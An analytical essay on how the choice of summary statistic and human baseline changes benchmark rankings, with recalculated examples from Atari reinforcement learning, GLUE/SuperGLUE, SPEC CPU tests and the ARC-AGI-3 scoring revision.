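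Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tested how the choice of tasks affects rankings. They trained programs on recorded behaviour and compared them on 57 control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, using scores relative to the expert that produced the recordings. They then drew 2,000 random subsets of the tasks at each of several sizes. In 24.7% of the subsets of 10 tasks, one program came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap but did not win on the full set. The share was 20.8% with 15 tasks and about 10% with 25. These figures probably understate the problem, because every subset overlaps with the full set it is compared to.

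The same study found that in 92% of the cases examined, changing a program's training settings altered its score more than repeating a run did. Repeated runs with the same settings don't reveal this variation, so a hundred runs with poorly chosen settings would give a precise estimate of the program's score with those settings, but not of how well it could do with better ones.

### Practice since 2021

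Agarwal and colleagues released their methods as the software library rliable, and the IQM has become a standard headline figure in this field. Mahankali, Hong and colleagues used the IQM for 57 Atari games in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports IQMs of 0.96 for its new agent and 0.84 for the one it builds on, along with a performance profile. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches both the IQM and performance profiles.

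The number of runs has changed less. Mahankali and colleagues used five per game for most of their experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used three on each of 56 games and resampled them 50,000 times. Resampling that many times removes the bootstrap's own noise, but the intervals are still based on three runs per game, and Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals based on three runs were too narrow.

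Some researchers also use the IQM for purposes it doesn't suit. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the runs of a single task, where there are far fewer scores to trim and the bootstrap is least reliable. Mahankali and colleagues take a higher IQM as a sign that their method improves scores on most games, but large gains on a few games with middling scores could produce the same result. They also report the probability of improvement, another measure from the 2021 paper, which gives the chance that one program beats another on a randomly chosen game by any margin.

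### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Lim and colleagues object that on Atari 100k the IQM removes whole games instead of unusual runs. Scores differ so much between games that nearly all of an agent's runs on Boxing or Krull fall in the top quarter, and nearly all its runs on Private Eye or Seaquest in the bottom quarter. Developers judged by the IQM have little reason to work on the games at the bottom.

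They list each game's average score over four agents published in 2022 and 2023, which is enough to check how much this matters. The next table summarises those 26 averages, with 1.0 as the human level, and shows how three changes affect each summary. The IQM here drops the six highest and six lowest games.

| Summary | Value | Six lowest scores doubled | Two highest scores doubled | Bank Heist score halved |
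|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.10 | +1% | +41% | −1% |
| Median | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −21% |
| Interquartile mean | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | −3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | +17% | +5% | −3% |
| Sym-HNS | 0.34 | +14% | +3% | −11% |

The objection is correct for these data, since doubling the scores on the six weakest games, which include Seaquest and Private Eye, does not change the IQM. The median is also insensitive to these games, and it is less stable. Bank Heist is one of the two middle games, and the next score below it is about half as high, so a bad result on Bank Heist lowers the median by a fifth. The geometric mean is sensitive to the weak games but changes little when a single score changes.

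Lim and colleagues propose Sym-HNS as a replacement. They split the games into the 13 where the four agents did well and the 13 where the agents did badly, take the arithmetic mean of each half, and combine the two with a harmonic mean. This showed that DIAMOND, which had the highest overall mean, was the worst of the compared agents on the 13 difficult games. However, the split depends on how four particular agents performed, and the highest scores still dominate the mean of each half.

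Trimming can also hide unreliable programs. *SUN* (2026) compares methods that encourage agents to explore mazes. One version of its method ranks second by the IQM but fifth by the median, because it fails completely in some runs on the two hardest mazes. The IQM trims those runs, while the median includes them because it is computed from each task's average over all runs. *SUN* prefers the IQM for this reason, since the IQM describes typical performance. Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that anyone looking for an algorithm that works reliably needs a summary that includes the worst results, and they use the mean.

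### What the experiment implies for the geometric mean

Agarwal and colleagues showed that the IQM is more stable than the median on Atari 100k, but they did not compare either with the geometric mean. Their appendix adds other measures, including the average of the lowest quarter of runs and the share of runs above the human level, none of which uses logarithms.

In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues tried stretching the horizontal axis of a performance profile where most runs lie and squeezing it at high scores. They warn that this treats each further point as worth less than the one before, which may be wrong when high scores are hard to get, as in games that require a lot of exploration. They were discussing a graph, but a logarithm also gives each further point less weight. The IQM and the arithmetic mean weight every point equally, which also ignores how hard the point was to get.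 On exploration games where agents score near zero, the logarithm gives early progress more credit than a linear scale does.

A geometric mean on Atari 100k would need a floor on the scores, because Lim and colleagues report normalised scores as low as −0.08 and frequent zeros in Freeway. They rejected a harmonic mean over all the games for the same reason. If researchers average the runs before taking logarithms, the geometric mean comes out too low on average, by about c²/(2N) on the log scale, where N is the number of runs and c is the standard deviation between runs divided by their mean. With c = 1 on every game, the shortfall is about 10% with 5 runs and 0.5% with 100. Unlike the median's bias, this bias always has the same sign, and it cancels in a comparison of two systems whose runs are equally noisy. All the runs from the 2021 study are public, so anyone could measure how a geometric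 mean behaves on them.

The run counts don't carry over to language models either. Each Atari run trains a new program, whereas a language-model benchmark usually gives one trained model several attempts at each task, and those attempts may vary much less than separate training runs. The median would still be biased wherever that variation can change which task is in the middle. When developers do retrain a language model, the number of runs needed can be just as high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to improving language models with reinforcement learning, estimates that proving a gain of 2 percentage points takes about a hundred training runs of each version, and proving a gain of 5 points takes 16.

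Some language-model benchmarks already report the summaries together. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well models write fast low-level code for processors, defines the geometric mean, the median and the IQM of the speed-ups. It uses the geometric mean in its main tables because speed-ups are ratios. Which of the three is the most conservative depends on the data. *KernelGenBench* says it is the median, but on the 26 Atari averages above, the geometric mean is a third lower than the median.

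## Published results re-scored with another summary

Researchers can test a summary without new experiments. They re-score published results with a different summary or human reference and check whether the conclusions still hold. The conclusions often change on Atari games but change much less on language tests, where the best-known reversal has a different cause.

### Zaxxon and the rise of the median

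Bellemare and colleagues had this problem with the first results on their Atari platform. They tested five learning programs on 55 games. All five used the same learning algorithm, but each described the game to it differently. For example, a program called LSH grouped similar-looking screens. The researchers used 37 simple policies as references, such as holding the joystick in one position throughout. On each game, the worst of these policies scored 0 and the best scored 1.

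LSH had by far the highest average, but only because of Zaxxon, a shooting game in which it earned 3,365 points and the best simple policy earned 2. Its normalised score there was therefore about 1,700, which alone adds about 31 to an average over 55 games. LSH was weak on most games. It did significantly better than BASS, another program, in 17 games and significantly worse in 36, and it also lost more games than it won against two of the other three programs.

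The median removed the effect of Zaxxon, and so did a second normalisation, in which the worst of the five programs scores 0 on each game and the best scores 1. LSH's lead over BASS in Zaxxon is then only 0.39. But this scale doesn't measure absolute skill. BASS scored a perfect 1 in Venture, where none of the programs came close to human play. A geometric mean would also have limited Zaxxon's effect. LSH scored 63% more than BASS in Zaxxon, which would raise its geometric mean over 55 positive scores by 0.9% relative to BASS's, whichever reference the researchers used.

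Bellemare and colleagues published averages, medians and full score distributions side by side. The Double DQN paper of 2015 also gave a mean and a median. Later researchers increasingly treated the median as the main figure. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde called the median more relevant because games with superhuman scores have a large effect on the mean. Fan cites the papers on DeepMind's MuZero (2020) and Muesli (2021) agents as examples of work that preferred the median.

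Fan also gives an example that helps explain the preference. Go-Explore, a program designed for games in which rewards are hard to find, has a higher mean score than Agent57, NGU and R2D2, three strong general agents, even though it fails at Breakout, Boxing and several other games.

### A mean of 1.45 and a median of 0.36

A mean and a median can put the same agent on opposite sides of the human level. In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called XTRA on some Atari games and then briefly trained it on others. On the nine new games with a human reference score, XTRA had a mean of 1.45 and a median of 0.36, where 1.0 is the human level.

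XTRA scored 7.69 in Demon Attack, 2.13 in Phoenix and 2.06 in Assault. Its other six scores were between 0.05 and 0.39. Demon Attack accounts for 59% of the total. The paper lists the result of each of the five training runs, so we can also recalculate the summaries using the worst or best Demon Attack run. We calculated the geometric means here and in the next two tables from the published scores.

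| Summary | As published | Worst Demon Attack run | Best Demon Attack run | Without Demon Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.45 | 1.08 | 2.27 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The arithmetic mean more than doubles when a single game's worst run is replaced by its best, and it falls below the human level when that game is left out. The geometric mean and the median stay well below 1 in every column, which is consistent with XTRA scoring below the human reference in six of the nine games.

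The median does worse in another of the paper's comparisons, of eight agents on five games. XTRA has the highest mean, but two older agents, SPR and CURL, have higher medians than XTRA. The next table adds EfficientZero, which XTRA is based on.

| Human-normalised score | XTRA | EfficientZero | SPR | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 5.75 | 3.81 | 1.96 | 2.47 |
| Assault | 2.92 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
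| Battle Zone | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Hero | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Seaquest | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.87 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Median | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

With five games, a comparison of medians can amount to a comparison on one game. XTRA beats SPR in four of the five, by a factor of more than four in Assault. SPR leads only in Battle Zone, but it has the higher median because that game gives the median score for both agents. CURL's median is also higher than XTRA's only because of Battle Zone, where CURL's raw score is 1.6% higher.

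The choice of summary also affects which version of XTRA looks best. While XTRA trains on a new game, it also keeps training on the old ones, weighting each old game by how relevant it seems. To test whether this weighting helps, Xu and colleagues built a version that weights the old games equally. They compared both versions with EfficientZero on ten games, dividing each score by EfficientZero's.

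| Summary of the ratios to EfficientZero | XTRA | XTRA with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Geometric mean | 1.21 | 1.06 |

The adjustment lowers the arithmetic mean but raises the other two summaries. The version without it scored 4.4 times as much as EfficientZero in Demon Attack and twice as much in Phoenix. In the arithmetic mean, these two gains outweigh its losses in other games, including a drop of three quarters in Wizard of Wor. Xu and colleagues noticed that the version without the adjustment had a low median, and they kept the adjustment.

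Re-scoring can't determine which of these answers is right. The adjustment suits a developer who wants one agent that improves on most games, but not someone who wants the highest possible score in Demon Attack. The calculation shows that whether the adjustment helps depends on the summary, which a reader who saw only one row of the table would not know.

### World records instead of a tester

The human reference can change a conclusion as much as the summary can. Toromanoff and colleagues objected that the professional tester used as the reference on the usual Atari scale was far from the best human player. They collected world records for 58 games and scored them on the tester's scale, which gave a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then one of the strongest agents, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

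Rainbow scored twice as much as the tester in a typical game. When the world record replaced the tester's score as 100%, with random play still at 0%, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%. Rainbow beat the record in two games.

These figures also show that dividing arithmetic means does not reliably convert a result from one reference to another. Dividing Rainbow's mean of 800% by the records' mean of 99,300% gives 0.8%, but the mean of its scores against the records is 24.1%. The first result depends mostly on a few games with enormous records, and the second on the games where Rainbow came closest to the record. With geometric means of positive scores on the same games, both calculations would give the same answer. With medians, the results are close here, at 4.5% and 4.2%, but they may not be on other data.

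Fan and Xiao applied both references to eight agents, including their own agent, GDI-H³, over 57 games. The table below shows five of the eight, with all scores in per cent. The capped mean limits each game's score to between 0 and 200% of the record.

| Agent | Mean, tester = 100 | Median, tester = 100 | Mean, record = 100 | Median, record = 100 | Capped mean, record = 100 | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
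| GDI-H³ | 9,620 | 1,146 | 154 | 50.6 | 71 | 22 |
| Agent57 | 4,762 | 1,933 | 126 | 43.6 | 76 | 18 |
| R2D2 | 3,373 | 1,342 | 99 | 33.6 | 60 | 15 |
| Muesli | 2,538 | 1,077 | 76 | 24.9 | 49 | 5 |
| Rainbow | 874 | 231 | 28 | 4.9 | 28 | 4 |

The two median columns score the same play by the same agents and differ only in the human reference. GDI-H³ ranks fourth of the eight agents against the tester and first against the record. This is a real case of the effect in the earlier three-task example, where a new baseline changed which task was in the middle. If every normalised score were positive, the geometric mean would rank the agents identically on both scales.

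The mean is sensitive to extreme scores even with world records as the reference. GDI-H³ has a mean of 154%, yet it beat the record in only 22 of 57 games. With the cap, its mean falls to 71% and Agent57 has the highest mean. MuZero, also in Fan's review, has the highest median on the tester's scale. So any of three agents can rank first, depending on the summary and the reference.

Fan recommends the world-record baseline, which favours Fan's own agent on both the plain mean and the median. This doesn't invalidate the argument for the baseline, but it is a reason to look at the capped column as well. GDI-H³ also trained on far less play than Agent57 (200 million frames per game against 100 billion), so a ranking by final score alone leaves out much of what Fan and Xiao wanted to show.

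The re-scoring weakens the claim that these agents were superhuman. Agent57 outscored the tester in all 57 games, and Fan reports that its developers called this superhuman performance, but it beat the world record in only 18. Fan counts at least 35 records that no agent had broken, but this is 57 minus the 22 that GDI-H³ broke, and other agents may have broken some of the remaining 35.

A world record is a much harder standard than ordinary human skill. Players set these records over several hours of play, and the reference uses the best recorded result for each game, so it probably exceeds what any one person could achieve across the whole set. An agent can be better than a professional tester and still far below the world record, and neither comparison measures it against a typical player.

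Test conditions also affect scores. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, in which the game randomly repeats the agent's last action and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life. Its median fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the record. That drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules, which represents several years of research.

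The maximum length of a game also affects the mean more than the median. Raising the limit from five minutes to effectively no limit increased Rainbow's mean from 14.9% to 24.5% (a 65% increase) and its median from 2.35% to 2.83% (a 20% increase). In some games a skilled agent never dies, so its score grows for as long as the researchers let it play, and these games are often the outliers that already dominate the mean.

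### Language tests and the human line

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) re-scored four collections of language tests: GLUE, SuperGLUE, XGLUE and XTREME. Most of the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE ask a model to classify sentences or answer questions about a text, and the scores run up to 100. The official leaderboards used arithmetic means. By May 2021, several models had passed the human score on GLUE, and two had done so on SuperGLUE. DeBERTa, a language model from 2020, was first on both.

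Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the results with geometric and harmonic means. Humans rose from 16th to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. They conclude that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE. However, their tables of task scores show that the new means did not cause humans' rise in the rankings.

The official SuperGLUE average covers eight tasks, and the recalculated means add two diagnostic tests. Humans did much better than the models on one of these tests, scoring 76.6 against DeBERTa's 66.7. The table separates the effect of adding the tests from the effect of changing the summary.

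| SuperGLUE | Humans | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 8 tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Geometric mean, 8 tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Harmonic mean, 8 tasks | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Arithmetic mean, 10 tasks | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Geometric mean, 10 tasks | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Harmonic mean, 10 tasks | 88.0 | 86.9 |

DeBERTa leads on all three means when eight tasks are scored. Adding the two diagnostic tests puts humans ahead on all three. Two lower-placed models, PAI Albert and Nezha Plus, also swap places under all three means when the tests are added.

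GLUE has a similar mismatch. The models' geometric means include a diagnostic test, on which DeBERTa scored only 53.2, but the human mean leaves it out. On the ten tasks for which both DeBERTa and humans have scores, DeBERTa stays ahead, with a geometric mean of 90.5 against 86.9 and a harmonic mean of 90.1 against 86.2.

A table in the paper's appendix points to the error. It divides each model's GLUE scores by the human scores, with a human diagnostic score of 76.6 filled in, and gives DeBERTa a geometric mean of 1.004 times the human level. The main table gives DeBERTa 86.2 and humans 86.9, a ratio of 0.99. The geometric mean of ratios always equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the two tables can't cover the same tasks.

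On XTREME and XGLUE, which test models in many languages, the order stayed the same. Shavrina and Malykh attribute this to the large gaps between systems. A stronger reason is that the higher-placed system often scored at least as high on every part of the benchmark. On XTREME, humans scored higher than the leading model, VECO, in all three categories where both have results. On the nine language-understanding tasks in XGLUE, the leading model, FILTER, matched the baseline model on one and beat it on the other eight. No summary discussed here could reverse the order in either comparison, so these two cases provide no evidence about which summary is better.

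XTREME also shows how badly missing data can distort a geometric mean. Humans have no score for its fourth category, sentence retrieval, and the table contains a placeholder of 0.00001. Shavrina and Malykh correctly left it out and obtained a human geometric mean of 93.2. Counting the placeholder as a score would have reduced the geometric mean to 1.7, but the arithmetic mean only to 70.

### The median on the same language scores

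Shavrina and Malykh did not try the median, because with about ten tasks it can give competing systems the same result. It is still worth calculating here because it can change whether a model scores above or below humans. The next table shows DeBERTa's score on each task as a percentage of the human score, using only the tasks included in both the official human and model averages.

| DeBERTa, human = 100 | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
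|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 104.4 | 101.0 |
| Geometric mean | 104.2 | 100.9 |
| Median | 100.0 | 99.4 |

On SuperGLUE, DeBERTa is above the human level by both the arithmetic and geometric means, but below it by the median. It beat the human score on only three of the eight tasks, but one of those wins was large. On MultiRC, a reading test, it scored 75.95 against the human score of 66.85.

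With the median, who comes out ahead also depends on whether we divide by the human scores first. The median of the raw SuperGLUE scores is 93.75 for DeBERTa and 92.55 for humans, which puts DeBERTa ahead, while the median of the ratios puts it behind. The geometric mean gives DeBERTa the same 0.9% lead whether we divide task by task or compare the two overall scores.

A lead of 0.9% is too small to support much of a conclusion, whichever summary produces it. Shavrina and Malykh point out that researchers measured human performance differently from task to task. They say the human scores for GLUE came from no more than 200 examples per task. At 90% accuracy, 200 examples give a standard error of about 2 points on a single task, which doesn't include uncertainty from who the humans were or how hard they tried.

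### Why accuracy scores move less

On the nine Atari games, XTRA's arithmetic mean is 3.4 times its geometric mean. On ten SuperGLUE tasks, the arithmetic mean of the human scores is less than 1% above their geometric mean. The gap is larger on Atari because XTRA's scores there are more widely spread relative to their average.

Write m for the arithmetic mean and v for the variance of the scores. When the scores are all fairly close to m, the logarithm of a score x is approximately

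log x ≈ log m + (x − m)/m − (x − m)²/(2m²)

Averaging over the tasks removes the middle term, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The last term becomes v/(2m²), so

geometric mean ≈ m × (1 − v/(2m²))

The human scores on the ten SuperGLUE tasks have a mean of 89.4 and a standard deviation of about 11. The formula gives a geometric mean of 88.8, and the exact value is 88.7. DeBERTa's scores have a similar spread, so its mean falls by almost the same amount. Switching to the geometric mean can reverse the ranking of two systems only if their arithmetic means differ by less than the two reductions do. Here the reductions are 0.71 and 0.65 points, so the ranking could have reversed only if the arithmetic means were less than 0.06 points apart.

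Even with an upper limit on the scores, this stability requires them to stay well above zero. GPT-5's scores were also capped at 100 in Fourati's re-analysis, but one zero among ten areas pulled its geometric mean far below its arithmetic mean. New, difficult tests with many scores near zero are therefore much more sensitive to the choice of summary than GLUE and SuperGLUE were in 2021.

High accuracy scores are also stable partly because they count correct answers instead of mistakes. On QNLI, a GLUE task about whether a sentence answers a question, DeBERTa scored 99.2 and humans scored 91.2. DeBERTa's accuracy was therefore 9% higher than that of humans, while its error rate was one-eleventh of theirs. A geometric mean of error rates would give this task far more influence. It would not work on SuperGLUE, because humans made no recorded mistakes on two of the tasks.

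## Scoring rules that benchmark designers chose and changed

Benchmark designers have to choose a scoring rule before most of the systems exist, and they sometimes change it once scores come in. Researchers who re-score old results can instead try every summary on the same data. The designers' documents show which problems came up in practice, but they are weaker evidence on which summary is best, because a designer can adopt a sound rule for a mistaken reason.

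### A median over runs and a geometric mean over programs

SPEC's processor tests use the median to combine three runs of the same program and the geometric mean to combine results from different programs. The 2017 version, which SPEC retired in November 2026, has 43 programs in four suites. SPEC has testers run each program two or three times to check that the results are repeatable. If there are only two runs, the slower time counts. The software divides the reference machine's time for each program by the tested machine's time, and the suite's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over its 10 or 13 programs.

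The two levels need different summaries because their numbers vary for different reasons. Three runs of one program on one machine should take the same time. If they take 100, 101 and 140 seconds, something such as a background update probably slowed the last one. That slow run doesn't affect the median, which is 101, but it raises the arithmetic mean to 114. The ratios on ten programs differ because a processor is better at some kinds of work than others. A geometric mean uses every ratio, whereas a median would discard most of that information.

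Taking the slower of two runs stops a tester from publishing a lucky one, and it raises the reported time only slightly. If run times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% of the mean, the slower of two is on average 0.56% above the mean.

A median over runs suits AI systems less well, because their runs often end in either success or failure. Suppose a system solves a puzzle in 40% of its runs. The median of three runs is a success 35% of the time, and the median of a hundred runs is almost always a failure. The expected average is 40% for any number of runs.

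SPEC's graphics group also adopted a geometric mean, in May 1995, after more than a year of discussion. Its benchmark, SPECviewperf, measures how many frames per second a computer draws in several weighted tests. Licea-Kane explains the choice in *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf® Composite Numbers* with an example of two equally weighted tests. The geometric means are added to the example here.

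| Frames per second | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.0 | 100 | 50.5 | 10.0 |
| System B | 1.1 | 100 | 50.55 | 10.5 |
| System C | 1.0 | 110 | 55.5 | 10.5 |

B and C each improve on A by 10% in one test. C's improvement raises the arithmetic mean about a hundred times as much as B's, but both raise the geometric mean equally.

Licea-Kane also argues, mistakenly, that the geometric mean is correct because the weights are shares of time, so the composite equals the frame rate of a 100-second session that gives each test its share of the seconds. That frame rate is the arithmetic mean. With 50 seconds of each test, System A would draw 50 frames in the first and 5,000 in the second, or 50.5 frames per second overall. The group therefore chose the geometric mean, which treats equal percentage gains equally, partly for a reason that supports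 the arithmetic mean.

Licea-Kane warns that any composite can act as a "filter" that hides important information, and advises readers to also look at every test result and not to rely on synthetic benchmarks alone. SPEC nevertheless requires anyone who publishes CPU 2017 results to include the suite's baseline composite.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in AI reasoning. Players get no instructions and must work out the goal by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels, and the official leaderboard uses 55 unpublished games.

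The score depends on how many actions a system needs. Fewer is better, so the human figure goes on top of the ratio. Write a for the system's actions on a level and h for the human baseline, which in March 2026 was the second-lowest action count among the people tested. The original rule was:

level score = min(1, h / a)²

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

total score = arithmetic mean of the game scores

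Here S₁ to Sₙ are the scores on a game's n levels, and an unfinished level scores zero. The weights favour later levels because the first is a tutorial that even random play can sometimes complete. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system scores 25% for finishing it in 20 actions and 4% for finishing it in 50. The foundation planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions, to limit the cost of testing.

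The designers score each level separately because levels differ in length. In one game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly measure level 6. They capped the level score at 100% so that a shortcut could not dominate the overall score. Without the cap, a system that solved a 20-action level in 2 actions would have a ratio of 10.

The designers squared the ratio to penalise wasted actions more heavily. When the scores are averaged, squaring also favours systems with uneven performance. Suppose system A matches the baseline throughout one game and completes nothing in another, while system B completes both games with 1.67 times the baseline number of actions on every level. A averages 50% and B averages 36%. Without squaring, A would still average 50%, but B would average 60%.

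An arithmetic mean is easy to defend for this benchmark because most early results were failures. A median over 55 games is zero for any system that completes no level in 28 of them, and a geometric mean would depend mainly on the floor used in place of zero scores. The arithmetic mean rises with the first successes, but a few levels then decide the ranking. Completing level 3 of one six-level game at the baseline adds 3/21 of a game, or 0.26 percentage points, to the total. The best model's total was 0.37% when the benchmark opened.

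### The April 2026 revision

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rule to 14 April, three weeks after the benchmark's release. The rule made the median player on each level the baseline and raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change, based on human tests and nearly a million scorecards from the public games.

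The old baseline could depend on luck. On at least one level, players had to guess which opening choice led to the shortest solution, and a wrong guess ruled out that solution however well they played afterwards. The second-best player, whose result set the baseline, had probably guessed right.

Under the old cap, one weak level also lowered a player's score too much. Some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100%, because the margin earned no credit.

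Another advantage of the median is that it depends less on how many people play than the second-best result does, since a larger group is more likely to include two exceptional players. The second-best of 10 players is at about the 18th percentile on average, and the second-best of 50 is at about the 4th. Most of the public games had between 10 and 15 players, but one had 54, so systems faced a stricter standard in that game under the old rule.

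ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the baseline as the "upper median" action count among people who completed the level. With an even number of players, this is the higher of the two middle counts. If ten people completed a level in 18, 20, 24, 26, 28, 30, 35, 41, 55 and 90 actions, the baseline would be 20 under the March rule and 30 under the April rule.

| Actions used | Level score, March rule | Level score, April rule |
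|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 115% |
| 25 | 64% | 115% |
| 30 | 44% | 100% |
| 60 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 4% | 9% |

Scores below the caps are proportional to the square of the human baseline, so raising the baseline by half multiplies them by 2.25. A baseline mistakenly set 10% too high inflates them by 21%.

The table caps the score after squaring the ratio. The formula in the revised paper caps the ratio first, which would allow a score of 132%. But ARC Prize gives 1.15 as the maximum score, and *VISTA* (2026), which tests a game-playing system with the official scoring program, also gives the level score as min(1.15, (h/a)²).

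This example keeps the baseline fixed to isolate the effect of the higher cap. A system completes a six-level game, using 20% fewer actions than the baseline on five levels and 25% more on level 4, which scores 64%. The game score is 93% with the old cap. With the new cap it would be 105%, but the rule reduces it to 100%. Strong levels can now make up for a weak final level if the system uses no more than about 26% more actions than the baseline there.

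A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that completes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was.

The new baseline stays the same as the old one when only two or three people complete a level, because the upper median is still the second-best player. This is true of the last level in five of the 25 public games.

### Whether the median player would score 100%

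The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. In ARC Prize's public data, people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. The data also show how far each of the ten best players got in each game. In the five games that had exactly ten players, this covers everyone, and their scores would average 67% even if each had been perfectly efficient on the levels they completed. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary participant would get on these games, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

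In a related criticism, the forum post *momom2's shortform* accuses the benchmark's designers of choosing measures that guarantee a high human score and penalise any system below the human level, while hiding how far a system exceeds it. The criticism is partly right. The launch paper set people's 100% beside AI scores below 1%, but the 100% means that at least two people solved each game, while the AI scores measure efficiency. Still, replacing 100% with 67% or even 40% would leave a huge gap between people and the AI systems of March 2026.

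### How much the new rule changed the scores

The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives new scores for the four models in the original table. These scores all end in zero, so they may have been rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | March 2026 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

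The best score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. The new rule alone cannot have produced this table. The median player never uses fewer actions than the second-best, and the new cap is higher than the old one, so no system's score can fall if the game records and human data stay the same. But GPT 5.4's score fell from 0.26% to at most 0.25%, allowing for rounding.

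Something else must also have changed, such as the games, the human data or the models' runs. ARC Prize updated 15 public games on the day it changed the rule. The leaderboard uses private games, so those updates don't explain the drop, though similar changes to private games could.

The rule could explain the two leading models' results. Claude Opus 4.6's score would double if, on the levels that earned its points, the median player needed 1.41 times as many actions as the second-best, which is plausible with ten players. Gemini's score would hardly change if it had already matched the old baseline on the levels it completed. But completing one more level 3 in a new run would also add about 0.25 points, which is Claude's whole gain. The published totals aren't enough to separate these explanations, so the rule could account for any share of that gain, from none to all.

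ARC Prize says the net effect is an increase of about 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI. This figure cannot refer to the four models in the table, because their largest gain is 0.25 points.

The cutoff makes exact re-scoring harder. If it stays at five times the baseline, a higher baseline also gives systems more actions before they have to stop. A run that ended after 100 actions under the old limit might have completed the level with 150, but there is no way to tell from the old records.

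Changing the baseline can change which system ranks first under an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean prevents this only when all scores are positive and below the caps, and most of the early scores were zero.

### Scores since the revision

Later gains are far too large for the rule to explain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The foundation released the latest results on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) covers them in a news report, *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 70.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 49.8%.

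These scores use the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With the second harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When comparing two ARC-AGI-3 scores, it is more important to check the harness than the April rule.

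With the second harness, the cap makes strong systems hard to tell apart. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average and scored 98.6%. A model that needed half as many actions as GPT-6 Astra could score at most 1.4 points higher. ARC Prize therefore publishes the action counts alongside the score.

A system can now get a perfect score even if it was slower than the median player on one level, because strong results on other levels can compensate. ARC Prize says that 100% means the system matched or beat the median player on every level, but that was true only under the old cap and baseline.

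Comparing scores across the revision is safe only when the gap is large. Claude Opus 5's 30.16% is about 80 times the best score of March, so the conclusion that models improved holds despite the rule change. The rise from 0.37% to 0.50% is too small to support that conclusion. SPEC reduces the risk of mistaken comparisons by putting the year of the suite in the name of the score, as in SPECrate2017, whereas ARC-AGI-3 scores kept the same name under both rules.

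### Speed-ups measured against an expert

Some coding benchmarks also divide a human cost by a system's cost, but they summarise the ratios very differently. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), AI agents try to speed up real software libraries that a human expert has already made faster. *PerfAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on 100 of the tasks, gives the formula:

speed-up ratio = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up

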